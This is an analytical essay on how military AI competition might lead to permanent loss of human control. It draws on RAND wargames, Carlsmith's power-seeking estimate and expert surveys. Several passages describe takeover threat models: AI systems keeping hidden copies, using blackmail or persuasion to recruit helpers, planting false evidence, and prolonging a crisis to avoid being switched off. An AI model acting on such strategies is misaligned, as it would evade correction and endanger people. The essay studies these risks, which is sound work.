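OpenAI's pauses show that people who understand a technology can stop when it frightens them, even if their competitors carry on. Rivalry therefore does not automatically lead to haste. But the pauses are much weaker evidence of what a state at war would do. OpenAI risked a temporary loss of revenue and market position, while an army that withdraws its autonomous drones for two weeks may lose soldiers every day and territory that it never gets back.

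The RAND model of two countries racing to AGI can put numbers on this difference. In the earlier example, a country gained 0.25 × 80 = 20 on average by hurrying alone, so a loss of 30 to each country from the shared danger was enough to make mutual restraint stable. Now suppose that the technology is just as dangerous, but the loser also loses a war and ends up with −300 instead of 20. The gap between first and second place widens from 80 to 400, so hurrying alone gains 0.25 × 400 = 100. This exceeds the loss of 30, so mutual restraint is no longer stable.

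War also removes some of the pressures that helped to stop the companies. Hugging Face was a separate business, free to publish what happened to it. The victim of a military system's misbehaviour might be the enemy, whose complaints nobody would believe, or a unit under orders to keep silent. So the officials who decide whether to pause may never hear about an incident that should lead them to do so.

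Restraint is therefore more likely to survive a war if states build it into their systems beforehand. A promise to slow down depends on leaders renewing it when they are frightened and most want to break it, but a nuclear lock keeps working regardless. States could agree in peacetime to test how military agents respond to impossible orders, or to give the agents a shutdown mechanism they cannot alter. Such measures would do little to slow a race for cheap drones, because the advantage is immediate and cheating is easy to hide. The prospects are better for the largest AI projects, which depend on visible data centres and a small number of companies, some of which have already stopped once.

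## Whether a failure could become permanent, and how likely the whole sequence is

If rivals fail to hold back and a military AI system acts against its operators, people can still cut its power, jam its radio links, bomb its computers or wait for its fuel to run out. The fifth step towards a Skynet-style outcome is permanent loss of control, which requires every one of these measures to fail or to succeed only by causing ruinous harm.

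### What a system would need to hold out

An AI system would need at least four things to withstand the response:

- access to armed force, or to services such as electricity and water that people cannot do without
- a way to survive attempts to stop it, such as hidden copies on other computers
- people or machines to repair it and keep it supplied with power
- enough ability to stay ahead while its opponents learned how it worked

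Separate networks limit which weapons an AI could control, since a program that runs a drone fleet cannot launch a submarine's missiles if no data link connects the two. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes a 2025 RAND study that considered three ways AI might bring about nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in the decision, AI could take over launch systems through their computer links, or it could deceive the people in charge with propaganda or false technical data. Separate networks would help prevent a takeover of launch systems, but they would do little to protect a president from false data.

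A bigger obstacle is the AI's dependence on human labour, which Richards and colleagues count among the checkpoints on any path to extinction. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists ways an AI system could get people to work for it, including payment, promises, persuasion and blackmail. Most of these depend on a functioning society, since wages are worthless when there is nothing to buy. A system that needed human workers would therefore have good reason not to begin as Skynet does, with a nuclear war that wrecks the power grid. It might last longer by keeping the economy running and making itself hard to remove.

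Robots could eventually replace the workers. RAND has warned that a hostile AI system may need only a software update to take control of millions of robots. But robots need parts and electricity, so the system would also have to control and defend mines, factories and power stations.

A system that seized all of America's forces would still face China's and Russia's, which run on different software. Carlsmith does not think that an AI system that sought power would necessarily get it, and he finds it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious failures. The system would have some advantages in a fight, though. Biological weapons could not hurt it, and it might lack what he calls a "return address". A state cannot easily deter a program with copies in a dozen countries the way it can deter another state by threatening its cities.

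The fight might also end in a stalemate. Carlsmith imagines that people might be unable to destroy every copy of the system without shutting down the internet, or that it might hold weapons so powerful that fighting on would be disastrous. People might then agree to share power with it. He doubts this would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would keep seeking more power. A stalemate would meet the fifth premise even if most of humanity were still alive, since people could regain control only by accepting ruinous damage.

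### What RAND could not rule out

The RAND study used a much higher threshold, the death of every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team examined only whether an AI system could cause human extinction, not whether one would try.

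Even if an AI system fired all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, the team expected some people to survive and possibly rebuild. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

The team could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI system would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. It could also combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons where survivors had gathered.

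The clearest threat came from greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's yearly plastic production, could make the Earth too hot to live on. An AI system would have to organise their production and hide it from international monitoring. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

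Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. None of the three scenarios could happen by accident.

These results offer limited reassurance about Skynet, because the scenario does not require human extinction. The nuclear war in the films leaves survivors, and a war that killed three billion people and left a machine in command of the remaining weapons would still meet the fifth premise. A system whose only objective was to stop people from interfering with it would not need to aim for extinction.

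AI runs on infrastructure that people maintain. The RAND report argues that if enough people died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". A Skynet built today would therefore probably destroy itself if it killed that many people. This protection will weaken as automation spreads, and armed forces have their own reasons to want bases and weapons that need fewer people.

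Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would help against an attack by either an AI or a government.

### How rivalry could weaken the response

People would have the best chance of stopping a rogue system if they recognised it early and acted together, and rivalry makes both harder. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn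 that AI agents launched the attack on their own and are spreading through computers worldwide and taking control of factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread. They could not do both, so a government that wrongly blamed China would spend the first week preparing to fight the country whose help it needed most. An AI system capable of deception could encourage this mistake by planting evidence.

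The players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. But they doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines, which belong to many private companies and may come from abroad. Some suggested building physical off switches into such machines. The exercises cannot show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumed it had happened. They also tested only American reactions, so they don't show whether China would have agreed to help.

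A government that correctly suspected its AI system of turning against it might still be afraid to switch it off. Suppose the system runs the country's air defences and would take a week to replace. Officials see a 5 per cent chance that it has turned against them, and they consider that outcome as bad as an enemy attack on an undefended country. In peacetime they might put the chance of an attack that week at 1 per cent, so they would switch the system off. In a crisis they might put it at 20 per cent and leave the system on. A system able to predict this could avoid being switched off by prolonging the crisis.

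If both countries suspected problems with their own AI systems, each would find it safer to switch them off if the other did the same. They would have to arrange this while each feared an attack from the other, and each would want proof that the other's defences were down. An AI incident channel between them might help, but only if they had already discussed what would count as proof.

Secrecy could prevent people from learning from smaller failures. Carlsmith expects early accidents to lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans on some systems. He points out that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. But he says this kind of correction could fail if AI improves too fast for people to learn from each accident, if safer methods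 put whoever uses them at a disadvantage, or if a system behaves well until long after deployment and then turns against people.

All of this assumes that people hear about the accidents. An army that hid a failure from its enemies would also hide it from most of the legislators, engineers and allies who could help prevent the next one.

### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control permanently without any AI system attacking them or even disobeying. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they cannot function without them. Around 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their income and bargaining power, and companies and governments would have less reason to consider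 what people wanted.

The possibility that soldiers and police will refuse orders restrains elected governments as well as dictators. Automated forces would remove that restraint, and AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grew. Governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and a government that depended on taxes from AI companies might become less accountable too.

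Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would allow this partly because states compete with one another, in economic development and regulation as well as in defence. Each handover could look like a success at first, with less crime and corruption and better public services. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones. In the worst case, people in a nominally rich country would struggle to meet their basic needs.

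This route depends on states competing and delegating to AI, but not on AI defying them, so it does not by itself lead to a Skynet-style loss of control. It could still make a later AI rebellion much harder to reverse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process in which smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. If officers could no longer fight without AI, their army might lose to a rogue system that an earlier generation of officers would have beaten.

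*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful, because people who lost their jobs and influence might strike, riot or elect a government that restricted AI, long before the state could do without them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and culture in favour of more automation, and that those who resisted would eventually lose out to those who did not. This argument is more convincing for companies than for states. A company that falls behind can go bankrupt, but North Korea has been far behind its neighbours for decades and still exists.

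### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report contains the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of a chain of events like this one. He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, estimates how likely each is if all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the results. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or engineering.

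| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
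| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the report's separate figures gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without revising those figures. If the first premise were certain, the product would rise only to about 8 per cent, so faster AI progress alone would not quite explain the change.

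None of the premises in Carlsmith's argument is specifically about rivalry, but rivalry affects several of them. He expects less responsible developers to use dangerous systems despite the risk, and others to feel pressure to follow or "get left behind". He is also pessimistic about international coordination. But his estimate covers every kind of developer and includes catastrophes that involve no military.

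### The five steps multiplied

The same method can be applied to the path from military competition to a Skynet-style loss of control. Both sets of figures below are invented for illustration and cover the period up to 2050. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Sceptical illustration | Worried illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry: major powers compete for military advantage through AI | 90% | 95% |
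| Haste: they field advanced systems before they know how to control them | 50% | 90% |
| Delegation: such a system gets broad authority over the use of force | 20% | 70% |
| Defiance: it acts against its operators on a large scale and resists correction | 5% | 50% |
| Permanence: people never regain control, or do so only at ruinous cost | 2% | 30% |
| All five | 0.009% | 9% |

The sceptic's figures give a chance of about 1 in 11,000 and the worrier's give about 1 in 11, which is roughly a thousand times higher, although the two almost agree about rivalry. Rivalry and haste together account for less than a twofold difference, delegation accounts for a factor of 3.5, and defiance and permanence together account for a factor of 150. These figures are invented, and others would divide the gap differently. But if people do disagree most about defiance and permanence, more evidence of an arms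 race would do little to settle the argument.

Long chains can make a danger look too small, because people rarely give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, so each added step lowers the product. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. For example, a laboratory's AI system might escape and seize weapons that nobody had delegated to it. If the sceptic gave this a chance of only 0.1 per cent, it would be about 11 times as likely as the whole five-step chain. Carlsmith accepts this point about his own argument and says he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit his premises.

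The steps may also be more closely connected than people realise. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and that haste, delegation and defiance each have a 10 per cent chance in a careful world and a 90 per cent chance in a reckless one. Each step has a 50 per cent chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives a 12.5 per cent chance of all three. The correct figure is 36.5 per cent, because the three steps tend to happen in the same world. Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, since each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. But it is hard to imagine a reckless world in enough detail to estimate what would happen next.

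He tried to guard against such distortions by restating his argument with only three premises, and by estimating the chance that things would go well. His estimates stayed at about 5 per cent for a bad outcome and 95 per cent for a good one, but he deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement is a weak check. He also notes that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. For instance, a system that nobody gave weapons to would still have to acquire them.

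The other main criticism is that the inputs are guesses. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for his premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

Multiplying guesses is still useful for finding out where people disagree, but the result is no more reliable than the guesses. A figure like 0.009 per cent looks far more exact than current knowledge of the subject justifies.

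### What surveys have asked

Surveys can at least show whether one person's guesses are unusual. In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Rendall and colleagues cite its forecasts of AI progress. The combined answers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years.

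The survey also asked researchers about catastrophe, and their answers depended on the wording. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group gave a median of 10 per cent that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The second scenario should be less likely, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The averages were higher, at about 16 and 19 per cent, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

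This wording suits the question of permanence better than RAND's test, because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But AI researchers are not experts on war or forecasting, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

Forecasters with a good record are less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier contests. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before then.

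| By 2100 | AI experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times theirs for the smaller catastrophe. The participants spent months exchanging arguments and were paid partly for persuading each other, but the gap hardly narrowed. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so their record is weak evidence of how well they can forecast the year 2100. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks such as mathematics, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts may have chosen to study AI because it already worried them.

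Neither survey included a question about military competition as a cause of losing control of AI. The tournament had separate questions about nuclear war and about AI, and the researchers' survey had none about who would be using the AI or why. Their results therefore cannot serve as estimates of the five steps. It would be more useful to have the same people estimate the probability of a permanent loss of control if the United States and China agreed to limit military AI, and again if they went to war over Taiwan. The difference between the two estimates would show how much of the danger they attribute to rivalry. Both surveys also predate the summer of 2026, so the answers do not reflect what AI agents did then.
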